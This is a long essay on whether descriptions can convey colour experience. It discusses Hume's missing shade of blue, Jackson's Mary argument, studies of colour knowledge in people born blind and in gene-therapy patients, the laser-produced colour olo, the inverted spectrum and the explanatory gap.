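David Hume pointed out a possible exception to Locke's claim, although it went against his own theory that every simple idea is a copy of an earlier sensation. In a passage that the blog Rationally Speaking (2014) discusses, he imagines a man who has seen colours for thirty years but has never come across one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue in order, from the deepest to the lightest. Hume thinks the man will notice a larger gap between two neighbouring shades than between the others, and will be able to supply the missing shade from his imagination.

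If so, the man has a simple idea that he didn't copy from a sensation. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed* (Nelson, 1989) stresses how much Hume's project depends on the rule that this idea breaks. Hume called the case "so singular" that he saw no need to change the rule. *Critique of first argument against the thesis*, an online discussion of Hume, suggests that the man could take a darker blue and lighten it in his mind. Hume could accept this only if a shade of blue were not a simple idea, because lightening a shade treats it as having separable features.

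Finch (2015), in *A Test*, tried a version of this with shades of grey, asking 72 students to work out the proportions of black and white in shades missing from a series of 236. On the hardest test, four students got a missing shade right. But working out a proportion is different from imagining how a shade looks. A student could estimate the proportion from the shades on either side without picturing anything, or picture the grey perfectly and misjudge how much black was in it.

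The man in Hume's example does seem able to learn a colour from a description, since "halfway between these two" would probably be enough for him. But the description works because he has already seen both neighbouring colours, and he is less likely to be able to fill a wider gap. Someone who had seen red and yellow might be able to imagine orange, but someone who had seen only greys would have no colour to start from in imagining blue.

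### Mary in the black-and-white room

Philosophers often discuss a person in that last position. In 1982, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including what happens in the eyes and brain of someone who looks at a ripe tomato and why that person then says "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and built an argument on it:

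1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns a fact about colour vision, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Jackson added that the same argument would work for taste, hearing and bodily sensations. Mary knows exactly how red differs from green in wavelength and in its effects on the brain, so the argument does not depend on any shortage of contrasts.

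Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains the abilities to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. A person could read everything about whistling and still be unable to whistle, but this doesn't show that whistling involves non-physical facts. One objection is that people can know what a colour is like without having these abilities. A shopper looking at one of forty nearly identical paint cards knows how it looks, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out or picture it. Defenders can say that she has the ability while the card is in front of her, but it is then hard to say what the ability amounts to beyond seeing the card.

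The second reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. She already knew that people who see tomatoes are in a certain brain state. Now that she has been in that state, she has a phenomenal concept of it and can think "so they are in *this* state". Papineau would compare her to a fan who learns that Judy Garland was Frances Gumm. Critics ask why the new way of thinking about the state is so unlike the old one. When someone learns that Garland was Gumm, we can explain how she came to have two names. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why certain brain activity should feel like seeing red, which is the explanatory gap again.

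Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She isn't fooled, because she knows so much about her own nervous system that she can tell from her reactions that the banana is blue. Dennett thinks people find Jackson's second step obvious only because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal, when the story requires her to know everything. He is right that nobody can easily imagine this. But his story shows only that Mary could work out which colour she was seeing once she saw it. She might do so by noticing what the banana made her think and feel, as a doctor identifies an illness from its symptoms, without having known beforehand how blue looks.

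Jackson later gave up the argument and accepted that the mind is physical. Even if the argument fails against physicalism, it matters to definition because, according to the first two replies, reading cannot give Mary what seeing red gives her. If either reply is right, a person has to learn how red looks from an instance. Only Dennett's reply implies that a sufficiently complete description would be enough.

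*Temperature, Color and the Brain* notes that many colour scientists count black, white and grey as colours, and that in good light people see them with their cones, the cells in the eye that also make it possible to see red and blue. Mary therefore already uses the cones in her room that she will need outside it. Real people who have never seen red usually lack the cones needed to see it, so they are imperfect stand-ins for her, but they can show how much words can convey about colour.

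### What people born blind know about colour

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites earlier research which found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, understood that people can perceive colour only with their eyes, and knew that milk is white and that her dog was golden. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue.

Kim and colleagues tested how far this knowledge goes with 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each person sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two sets of piles match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns of the table are averages over individuals.

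| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | A blind person and the sighted group | A sighted person and the other sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, and pigs with flamingos because both are pink. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups. Colour was also the only one of the three features on which every blind participant's sorting could be distinguished from the sighted group's.

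Colour was hardest for blind people even though sighted people found it the easiest to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two and mostly chose the same ones, whereas their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering what others told them, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. This would explain why half the blind participants wrongly said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. (Sharks do have tiny scales, but only a fifth of the sighted participants said so.) Colour is hard to work out this way, since knowing that a swan is a bird isn't enough to infer that it is white.

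Locke's explanation is also possible. A sighted child who hears that polar bears are white can connect the fact to a memory of white things, while a blind child can only connect two words, and may forget the connection sooner. Kim and colleagues accept that their data do not rule this out. Either way, a short sentence could have taught blind participants each fact they missed.

In a later study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked whether blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes three experiments with 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. In the first, participants named a usual colour for each of 54 things and judged whether two things of the same kind would probably match. Only half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with almost all the sighted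 ones. But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books probably would not.

The second experiment used invented objects, so memory of particular facts cannot explain its results. Participants imagined exploring a remote island and finding things like a spiky green gem and a small yellow gadget, then judged how likely the next one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave similar answers. In the third experiment, participants explained why things had their colours. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, sighted participants said that polar bears were white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said that they were black to absorb heat. Their answer gets the colour wrong, but it shows a good grasp of what an animal's colour can be for.

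In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. The blind participants expected more colours in a fairy-tale book than in an instruction manual, because colours hold a child's attention. Their estimates tracked how useful colour would be for each object almost exactly as closely as sighted people's estimates did. The researchers also put the questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. Its estimates were similar, though they agreed with people's estimates less closely than people agreed with one another. The information must therefore be present in language, and a person can use it without having seen anything.

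The researchers present this work as evidence against Locke, who on their account thought that a blind person could learn isolated facts about colour but would lack any deeper understanding. They seem to have shown the opposite. Blind people understand well how colours are related, what people use them for and what causes them, but they know the isolated facts least well. This does not affect what Locke said about the blind man and scarlet, however. None of the tasks asked how scarlet looks, and it is hard to see how one could. If a blind person can answer a question from what she has heard and read, her answer cannot show that she knows more than words can teach.

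The results do count against a stronger claim that people sometimes take from Locke's story, that colour words mean nothing to someone born blind. A blind woman who asks a shop assistant for a red coat means the same colour as the assistant does, and she can complain if her friends tell her that the coat is green. She relies on other people to check the colour, just as most people rely on a jeweller to tell them whether a ring is gold.

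### First sight of red

People with achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition, have no colour vision. Their cones do not work, so they see in blurry shades of grey, using only their rods, the cells other people use in dim light. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist with the condition, was probably the nearest thing to a real Mary. He wrote in 1990 that his thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and of the eye's colour receptors did not help him understand what colours are really like. His testimony fits Jackson's second step, though Dennett could answer that Nordby was far from knowing everything.

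Since then, doctors have tried to restore the cones of people with achromatopsia by delivering a working copy of the faulty gene to the eye. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied three adults and a child who had been treated in one eye. Standard colour tests had found no improvement. But DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* describes a patient who had sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said it was glowing, and asked what colour it was. McKyton told her it was red.

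The researchers then designed more sensitive tests. In one, patients looked for a red stripe among grey stripes of different intensities, so they couldn't find it by its brightness. All four could do this with the treated eye and none with the untreated one. Two could find only red stripes, one could also find yellow ones, and one could find red, yellow and cyan. Red did not catch their attention as it does for most people. They were slow to find a red circle among grey ones, and took longer the more grey circles there were.

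The adults often said that they had no words for how red looked. When the researchers pressed them, they said that it "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane" from the background, as ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* reports. They used brightness and depth, which they had always seen, much as Locke's blind man used the trumpet. But they were describing something in front of them, whereas he was guessing.

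These reports are some evidence, though not very strong, that words fail where Locke said they would. People often can't describe a new smell either, until they have talked to others about it. The patients may also be seeing something quite unlike what other people call red. McKyton says that the researchers do not yet know whether the patients can tell one colour from another. If they can't, the woman with the bedspread is in a similar position to Grant's imagined child, who grew up among only red and blue objects. When she learns that the flowers are red, she may take "red" to mean that particular look, or anything that glows in that way. She would need to see more colours, and be able to tell them apart, to settle which meaning is right.

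Later results are mixed. *Visual Tract Integrity Before and After Gene Therapy in Congenital Achromatopsia* (Abramovitch, Bick and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of its three patients had a sudden "eureka moment" of seeing the full range of colours. *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy* (Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes seven people treated between the ages of 8 and 16. In most of them, signals from the cones reached the visual cortex after treatment, and these patients could detect patterns they could not see before. Two patients took a full set of colour tests, and they differed both in what they could do and in what they said they experienced.

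Age may be one reason for the limited results. The visual cortex matures over roughly the first ten years of life, and in people with achromatopsia the part that normally handles signals from the centre of the retina, where there are only cones, appears to be inactive. If Mary grew up without any colour, her brain might likewise be unable to process the red of a tomato, and she might leave the room and see a slightly odd grey. Jackson's argument assumes that this doesn't happen. The patients can't show which reply to Jackson is right, because they had not learned all the physical facts beforehand and their treated eyes gave them much less than Mary's would give her.

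### Seeing black and seeing nothing

Seeing black takes a working visual system, so a blind person who lacks one does not see black. Sighted people often suppose otherwise, because black is what they see when they shut their eyes. Seeing black usually also takes something lighter to compare it with. Black print in sunlight sends more light to the eye than white paper does in a dim room, and it looks black only because the page around it is so much brighter.

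People who have been totally blind from birth commonly say that they see nothing, not even black. They are surely right, but they can't have discovered this by comparing seeing nothing with seeing black, since they have never seen black. They know it because other people have told them that black is a colour that one sees. A person who once had sight is better able to compare. The BBC journalist Damon Rose, who lost his sight in childhood, wrote in 2015 that he missed darkness most, because shifting colours and lights always filled his view. He is blind but still has visual experience, and he can say so only because he remembers darkness.

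People who go blind can lose their memory of seeing. John Hull, a theologian who went blind in middle age, described a later stage he called deep blindness, in which he lost his visual images and memories and even the idea of seeing. Someone in that state may lack visual experience as completely as a person born blind, but has also lost much of what he would need to describe what is missing.

Sighted people can find a lack of visual experience in the region behind their own head, as Schwitzgebel told the participants in his beeper study, and a black book makes it easy to notice how this differs from seeing black. A woman who holds the book in front of her sees a black shape and can point to the edge where it meets the wall. If she keeps looking straight ahead and moves the book slowly round past her ear, it gets harder to make out until she no longer sees it. It doesn't merge into a larger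 blackness, because her view has no dark border.

So she can describe an absence of visual experience by contrasting it with seeing black. Black has a shape and a position in her view and can be next to white, but none of this is true of the region behind her. "Nothing" answers the question of what she sees there as well as it answered what it is like to be unconscious, but here she can explain how it differs from "black", which is the wrong answer.

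Because she is conscious, she can also check what is outside her view. If she hears a kettle behind her, she knows there is a place there that she isn't seeing, and she can turn round and look. When she faces forward again, she can compare seeing the kettle with not seeing it, a second or two apart, as often as she likes. A patient who has come round from a general anaesthetic can't go back and check the missing hour.

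## Olo, a colour seen only under laser stimulation

Almost everyone has at least one colour they have never seen. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes olo, a blue-green outside the range of colours that people can normally see. Only five people saw it in the experiments. Everyone else has to rely on descriptions, as Locke's blind man did for scarlet, though most of them have seen other blue-greens.

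### Three types of cone

The eye's cones come in three types, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. In *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour*, Mollon (2025) places their peak sensitivities in the yellow-green, green and violet parts of the spectrum.

A single cone cannot distinguish colours. Its response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a dim light at its best wavelength can produce the same response as a brighter light at another wavelength. *It's not easy seeing green* explains this limit, known as the principle of univariance. Colour vision therefore depends on comparing the responses of different types of cone. An orange light, for instance, excites L cones much more than M cones.

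Every wavelength that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both, so no lamp, paint or screen can excite M cones alone.

### How the researchers produced olo

Fong and colleagues got round this by controlling where the light landed. They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a patch of each observer's retina and identified the type of each. Eyes drift even when a person stares at one point, so an infrared camera tracked the patch while a computer aimed about 100,000 laser pulses a second at individual cones. When the pulses were aimed only at M cones, the observer saw a square of olo about as wide as a fingernail at arm's length, slightly to one side of the point they were looking at. The name comes from 0:1:0, the ideal ratio of L, M and S cone responses.

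The researchers estimate that only a third of the absorbed laser light went to the intended cones and the rest to their neighbours, so nobody has yet seen the colour that M cones would produce on their own.

Three of the five observers co-wrote the paper. The other two belonged to one of the laboratories involved but did not know the purpose of the study. A control condition makes it unlikely that this small, rather close group only saw what they hoped to see. On randomly chosen trials, the computer aimed each pulse about two cones off target, and the square went back towards the laser's ordinary colour. Observers could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background when the aim was right, but could only guess when it was off.

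To measure olo, the researchers showed it in alternation with an adjustable colour in the same place, and observers turned dials until the two looked alike. The adjustable colour could be light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated, or as far from grey or white, as ordinary light can be. Every observer had to add white light to olo to get a match, and the matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres, which look teal. Adding white makes a colour less saturated, so olo is more saturated than the most vivid teal that ordinary light can produce.

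The five observers made 222 matches, including matches to less exotic colours. They described olo as "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They consistently rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of matching hue. Adding white can shift a colour's hue slightly, so undiluted olo may differ slightly in hue from the teal it matched.

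### Whether olo is a new colour

John Barbur, a vision scientist at City St George's, University of London, told the Guardian that olo "is not a new colour" but "a more saturated green", according to GB News' *Scientists claim to have discovered new colour never seen before*. Mollon agrees that it is not a new hue, and thinks someone had probably seen it before. After someone stares at a colour for a while, light of the complementary colour looks unusually saturated, and Mollon thinks experiments should test whether this effect can produce a match for olo. Fong and colleagues had mentioned such effects in their paper, and noted that they are fleeting and so difficult to measure precisely.

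Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color* quotes the answer that Ren Ng, one of the Berkeley researchers, gave to the complaint about saturation. He asks us to imagine having seen only pastel pinks all our lives, until one day someone comes to the office in an intensely coloured shirt and people call the colour red.

Colour scientists usually describe a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness, so olo is new if saturation counts as part of a colour, but not if a colour is only a hue. Ng's comparison is still fair, since a person who had seen only pale pinks would not know how red looks, although red and pink can have the same hue. But it may exaggerate how different olo was from the vivid teals the observers had already seen. Nobody knows whether the step from those teals to olo is as large as the step from baby pink to red.

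In PsyPost's *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes*, Ng said he had expected olo to be the "greenest green you never saw" and was surprised when it looked blue-green. He knew which cones the laser would excite but still got the hue wrong. This mildly supports the view that Mary would learn something on leaving her room, although Dennett would say that Ng knew far too little about how the brain processes signals from the cones.

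### What a person who has not seen olo knows about it

Austin Roorda, another member of the team, said that nobody can convey olo in an article or on a monitor. The nearest colour on a screen is a bright turquoise (#00ffcc), and the artist Stuart Semple has made an imitation in paint called Yolo, according to Dezeen's *Stuart Semple replicates newly discovered colour with "very weird glowy teal" paint*. Someone who has seen these knows olo's approximate hue and that olo is more saturated than either.

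Hume's man, who had never seen one shade of blue, could try to imagine it by blending the shades on either side. Someone who has never seen olo can't do this, because olo has ordinary teals on one side and nothing familiar on the other. She can imagine a greyish teal, then a brighter one, then the brightest she remembers, and try to continue in the same direction, but she may well be unable to go further. If she were shown olo with the laser, though, she could probably say "this must be olo" as soon as the square appeared.

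So she has learned enough to pick out olo from all other colours, but she probably does not know how it looks. Her description is a definition by position, which identifies a colour by how similar it is to other colours.

### A colour's position among other colours

Psychologists have long collected judgements of how similar colours look. Gösta Ekman published a table of them in 1954, and *The ecological collapse of color* (2026) still uses it as data. Researchers map these judgements by placing similar colours close together. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that the hues then form a circle, although wavelengths of light form a line. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find them quite similar.

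Suppose someone rates how different five colours look, from 0 for identical to 10 for as different as colours can be.

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Green | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Blue | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Orange is then the colour that differs by 3 from red, 3 from yellow, 8 from green and 9 from blue. A person who had seen the other four but never orange could use this description to find it on a paint chart.

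If a second person gave the same ratings as in this table and somebody deleted the colour names, a reader could work out where the names belonged. Only orange has two 3s in its row. The single 10 is between yellow and blue, and yellow is the one that is 3 away from orange. Of the two colours left, red is also 3 away from orange, so the last one is green. A person blind from birth could do this as well as anyone, because it requires only arithmetic.

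### Opponent processing and chimerical colours

Definition by position can also describe colours that no object has. The philosopher Paul Churchland predicted several in a 2005 article, *Chimerical colors*, which he reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work*. He relied on opponent processing, the theory that the visual system combines the signals from the cones into three contrasts: green against red, blue against yellow, and black against white. In the version he used, which Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed, three kinds of opponent cell respond on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as the resting level. If L, M and S are the responses of the cones, and B is the brightness of the surroundings, all from 0 to 100, then:

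- green/red = 50 + (L − M)/2
- blue/yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
- black/white = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

A green/red value above 50 means red, and one below 50 means green. A high blue/yellow value means yellow, and a high black/white value means white.

A perfectly black patch in bright surroundings has L = M = S = 0 and B = 100, so its three values are 50, 50 and 0. No other inputs give a black/white value of 0. So according to the equations, nothing can look as dark as black and also have a hue.

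But opponent cells tire. If a person stares at a saturated yellow circle for twenty seconds, the blue/yellow cells, which yellow drives far above their resting level, gradually drop back towards it. When the person then looks at a black square, they fall below it. In Churchland's worked example for red, the cells lose 40 points. If the blue/yellow cells lose as much, the values for black become 50, 10 and 0, which represent a strong blue as dark as black. Churchland printed plates so that readers could try this, and he says they will see this blue. Staring at red and then looking at white should give a green as bright as white, which seems to glow like a coloured light bulb. Staring at pale blue-green and then looking at vivid orange should give an orange more intense than that of any ordinary surface.

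The model also implies that the same trick should produce little or no improvement on vivid red or green, since both are already at the limits of the scale. This prediction is useful because someone who simply liked the idea of impossible colours would have expected the trick to work on every colour.

Churchland reports that he tested 280 combinations of a colour to stare at and a background, about a tenth of those he listed, and found the model strikingly accurate. However, he was testing a theory he favoured on his own eyes, and its explanation of afterimages now looks doubtful. In one experiment in Witzel's *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025), ten people matched the exact colours of their afterimages for 72 starting colours. The matches closely followed a model in which the cones themselves adapt, and did not show the opposite colours that most researchers expected.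 Churchland had argued that fatigue in the cones was not the main cause. Witzel measured afterimages on grey backgrounds, so the experiments did not test Churchland's dark blue directly, and people may still see it even if his explanation is wrong.

Olo is a different problem for the equations. If M is 100 and both L and S are 0, the green/red value is 0, which is as green as possible, and the blue/yellow value is 75, which is well towards yellow. The equations therefore predict a slightly yellowish green, but observers saw a slightly bluish one. Stray light doesn't explain this, since olo also looked green or blue-green when produced with a yellow-green laser that hardly affects S cones.

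This failure fits a known problem. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes that the contrasts the early visual system computes between cones do not line up with red against green and blue against yellow. Optics & Photonics News' *Why Do Humans See Color in Four Hues?* (2026) describes a new explanation by Alexander Belsten and Bruno Olshausen. They propose that the brain represents the limited, mostly dull range of colours in natural scenes most simply in terms of these four hues. If they are right, a person cannot work out a colour's position from the cones alone.

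### The inverted spectrum

Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* raises the same possibility for tomatoes and grass. Suppose that tomatoes look to Ann the way grass looks to Ben, and grass looks to her the way tomatoes look to him. She learned "red" from things like tomatoes, so she calls them red, as Ben does. If every other colour she sees is rearranged to fit, her similarity ratings might match his. A definition by position would then describe red identically for both and miss the difference in its phenomenal quality.

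The usual reply is that such a swap would show up in the ratings, because the range of colours is not symmetrical. Saturated yellow, for example, is much lighter than saturated blue. If Ann's yellow and blue were swapped, a lemon would look dark to her, and Ben would soon notice her saying that its colour was closer to black than to white.

A swap of red and green is harder to rule out. If orange is removed from the table of five colours, red and green both differ by 6 from yellow, by 7 from blue and by 9 from each other, so nobody could tell which was which. Orange distinguishes them only because the table has no matching colour, such as lime, between yellow and green. Churchland's equations have the same weakness. If L and M are swapped, a green/red value of 80 becomes 20 and the other two values do not change. His model is therefore exactly symmetrical between red and green, and only asymmetries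 that it leaves out could reveal the swap.

In *A thought experiment*, Dennett denies that colour experiences are simple. He imagines Mr. Clapgras, who wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours inverted but his ability to think about colours intact. On this view, how a colour looks is bound up with the feelings and expectations it produces, so a swap that left those in place would be incomplete. A defender of the inverted spectrum can reply that someone whose colours have been inverted since birth has learned to find their own experience of tomatoes warm and exciting.

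### Comparing people without using colour names

Researchers can test how lopsided the range of colours is. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself.

Researchers usually compare two people's ratings by assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's red. That assumption would hide any swap between their colours, so Kawakita and colleagues gave a computer program two sets of colour-difference ratings without the colour names. The program searched for the pairing that best preserved the pattern, so that two colours far apart in one set had partners far apart in the other. The researchers then checked whether red had been paired with red.

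They did this for 20 random pairs of groups, each with 128 people of typical vision. On average, the program's best match for a colour was the same colour 51% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. The correct colour was among its top three matches 83% of the time and its top five 94% of the time. A swap of red and green between groups would have produced matches on the wrong side of the colour circle, so these figures make one unlikely.

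The program could not match colour-blind people with people of typical vision in this way. An earlier paper by the same team, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, shows how easily the usual method can miss this difference. With the colour names, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.57, which suggests a fair resemblance, but without them the program paired only 7.5% of the colours correctly.

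The results have limits that matter for Ann and Ben. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, which is too few to map 93 colours, so Kawakita and colleagues could compare only groups. If one person in a hundred had swapped colours, you could not tell from the averages. When the University of Tokyo announced the results, it said that comparisons between individuals were still to come. The conclusion also depends partly on how evenly the 93 colours are spread, because an uneven choice of samples can make a match unique, as orange did in the small table.

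Researchers also dispute what the ratings measure. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, who found that children's and adults' similarity judgements have similar structures, with subtle changes as children grow older. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025), Bosten and Franklin reproduced the changes by adding random errors to adults' answers, with more errors for younger children. On a four-point scale, errors push an average away from the ends, so a child who answers carelessly seems to find red and blue more alike. Bosten and Franklin add that differences at any stage of vision, beginning with the cones, could alter the ratings, so the ratings cannot isolate anything specific to phenomenal qualities.

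Kawakita and colleagues accept part of this. They say that ratings may reflect people's knowledge as well as their experiences, and that a match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Their earlier paper also found correspondences between human ratings and those of large language models such as GPT-4. If GPT-4 has no colour experiences, a system can reproduce much of the pattern without them. Even if Ann's and Ben's ratings agreed perfectly, all her colours could still differ from his while being related to one another in the same way.

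### Consciousness has no neighbours

Position may still help define particular experiences. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) suggests that it will be more informative for taste and smell than for colour, because people already know that orange is like red, but few could say whether most drinkers find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) goes much further, proposing that researchers ask people to compare scenes, or whole moments of experience, and build a map of them. The map might place dozing on a train closer to daydreaming than to doing arithmetic, and so define dozing by its neighbours.

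A map of experiences would not define consciousness in the same way. Every point on it would be an experience, so consciousness itself would have no position. Similarly, a map of the distances between towns shows which towns are close together, but a reader must already know that the dots are towns and not wells or churches. To give consciousness a position, someone would have to say how similar it is to something that isn't conscious. People can compare red with orange because they have seen both, but they can't recall how dreamless sleep felt and compare it with the taste of a wine.

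Someone who has never seen olo can approach it through a series of increasingly saturated teals. Perhaps she can approach unconsciousness in the same way, through increasingly faint experiences, from wide awake to drowsy to barely aware, and so at least learn in which direction to look. But a teal keeps its hue as it becomes more saturated, whereas a person falling asleep loses attention, detail, memory and muscle control at once. She would still have to work out which of these losses "unconscious" refers to. Block found the same problem with Searle's coma. She could also see olo with the laser, but she could not experience the end of the series of fainter experiences, if it has an end.

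## What in the brain could be blue

Someone who has never seen olo can locate it among the other colours, but its position does not tell her how it looks. A full account of what happens in an observer's brain might seem more likely to tell her. In 2010 Mitchell Porter, who had a background in theoretical physics, published a post called *Consciousness* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. He asked its members where the blue was in such an account. Most of them thought physics, mathematics and computer science could together describe everything. Many of their answers were rough versions of positions that philosophers have worked out in more detail.

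### Porter's argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. People see blue, so blue exists, if only in their experience.
2. If blue exists in experience, then something somewhere is blue.
3. According to physics, the world consists of particles and fields in space, and none of these is blue.
4. Arranging colourless things in space never produces blue.
5. So physics, as it stands, leaves something out.

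Porter argued that blue isn't just light of a certain wavelength, because people see blue in dreams, when no light is reaching their eyes. Another objection is that "blue" is only a word, and other languages divide up colors differently. Porter agreed that people group the shades in different ways, but said that the shades exist however anyone groups them.

Step 2 is more questionable than it looks. In 1956 the philosopher U. T. Place described a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy. As Brown and Papineau explain it, people who see a yellow square naturally suppose that the experience itself contains something yellow and square. Since nothing in the brain is yellow and square, they conclude that the experience is not a physical process. But an experience of a yellow square need not be yellow or square, just as a memory of a loud party isn't loud. One commenter, Hal, asked whether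 it would explain anything if the part of the brain that deals with red turned out to be red. People would then have to ask why the part that deals with the smell of sewage doesn't smell of sewage.

Porter answered that he meant a colour inside the experience, not one a surgeon could see in the brain. This saves step 2 by weakening it to the claim that some event in the brain has the quality a person notices when she sees blue. Many of Porter's opponents could accept that, so the argument now depends on step 4.

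### Chess and sweaters

Several commenters thought step 4 was a mistake about parts and wholes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, plays chess though none of its components is made of chess. Porter replied that chess is a special case because people decide by convention which electrical states count as moves, while the color blue doesn't seem to depend on anybody's convention.

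A commenter called Alicorn gave a better example. She was wearing a sweater, which consists of particles that are not sweaters, and nobody finds this mysterious. Porter replied that, apart from its purpose, a sweater is an object of a certain size, shape and substance. He could see how to get all of these by arranging atoms, but he could not see, even in principle, how to get redness that way. He compared the attempt to adding up positive numbers to reach −1.

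Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians do sometimes reach −1 by adding positive numbers. If *s* stands for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, then everything after the first term is twice *s*, so *s* = 1 + 2*s*, and *s* = −1. Physicists use related methods on sums that would otherwise be infinite. The method works only if "sum" no longer has its ordinary meaning. Porter similarly believed that physics could include blue only if people changed their idea of what physics describes.

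A more sober objection is that people know the rules of arithmetic because they made them, but know very little about what neurons can do. Porter's confidence that no arrangement of neurons could be blue is therefore weaker evidence than his confidence about −1. He was still right that the sweater is a poor comparison, because people can explain how fibres make a sweater but not how neurons make blue.

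### How the firing feels

Silas Barta, another commenter, borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A program in the language Lisp can generate a symbol with no content. It can check whether two such symbols are the same but can get no other information from them. Barta suggested that to see yellow is to feel the brain attach a label of this kind to data from the eyes. The idea would explain why a person can tell blue from green at a glance but doesn't know what to say when asked what blue is like, because the parts of her brain that produce speech would receive only the label.

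Porter objected to the word "feel" in the claim that blue is how it feels when neurons fire. A physicist can count the ions that cross a neuron's membrane and describe the electrical fields they produce, but the description contains no feeling. The claim therefore adds a property that physics doesn't include. Porter called this "dualism that doesn't notice it's dualism", meaning property dualism, the view that the brain consists entirely of ordinary matter but also has some non-physical properties.

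The charge of dualism fits some of the comments. One commenter wrote that nothing is actually red, and then that brains produce private sensations as surely as the sun produces radiation. Radiation is distinct from the sun, so taken literally, this comparison makes sensations an extra product of the brain. Another commenter, who rejected Porter's general view, agreed that people who call experience "what certain algorithms feel like from the inside" are dualists if they explain no further.

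The charge doesn't apply to someone who thinks that "how the firing feels" and "the firing" describe one event, as "Judy Garland" and "Frances Gumm" name one person. But they still have to explain, as with Mary, why the two descriptions seem so different.

### The explanatory gap

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine, 1983) gave this problem its usual name, the explanatory gap. Levine compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain turns out to be. Before people knew what heat was, they identified it by its effects, such as making mercury expand and some gases rise. Physics explains how moving molecules produce these effects, which leaves nothing about heat to explain. C-fibres can likewise account for pain's typical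 causes and effects. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that.

Levine makes the same point about colour. Suppose R is the complete physical story of what happens in someone who sees red, and G is the story for green. Levine finds it as easy to imagine G producing the look of a ripe apple as R producing it. If R explained that look, he argues, it should be hard to imagine G producing it instead.

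The gap and the trouble with definition appear to have the same source. People could define heat by its causes and effects, so a theory that explained those explained heat. They can't define the look of blue this way, because a list of causes and effects seems to leave out the look itself. So neuroscientists have no definition of it that their theories could satisfy.

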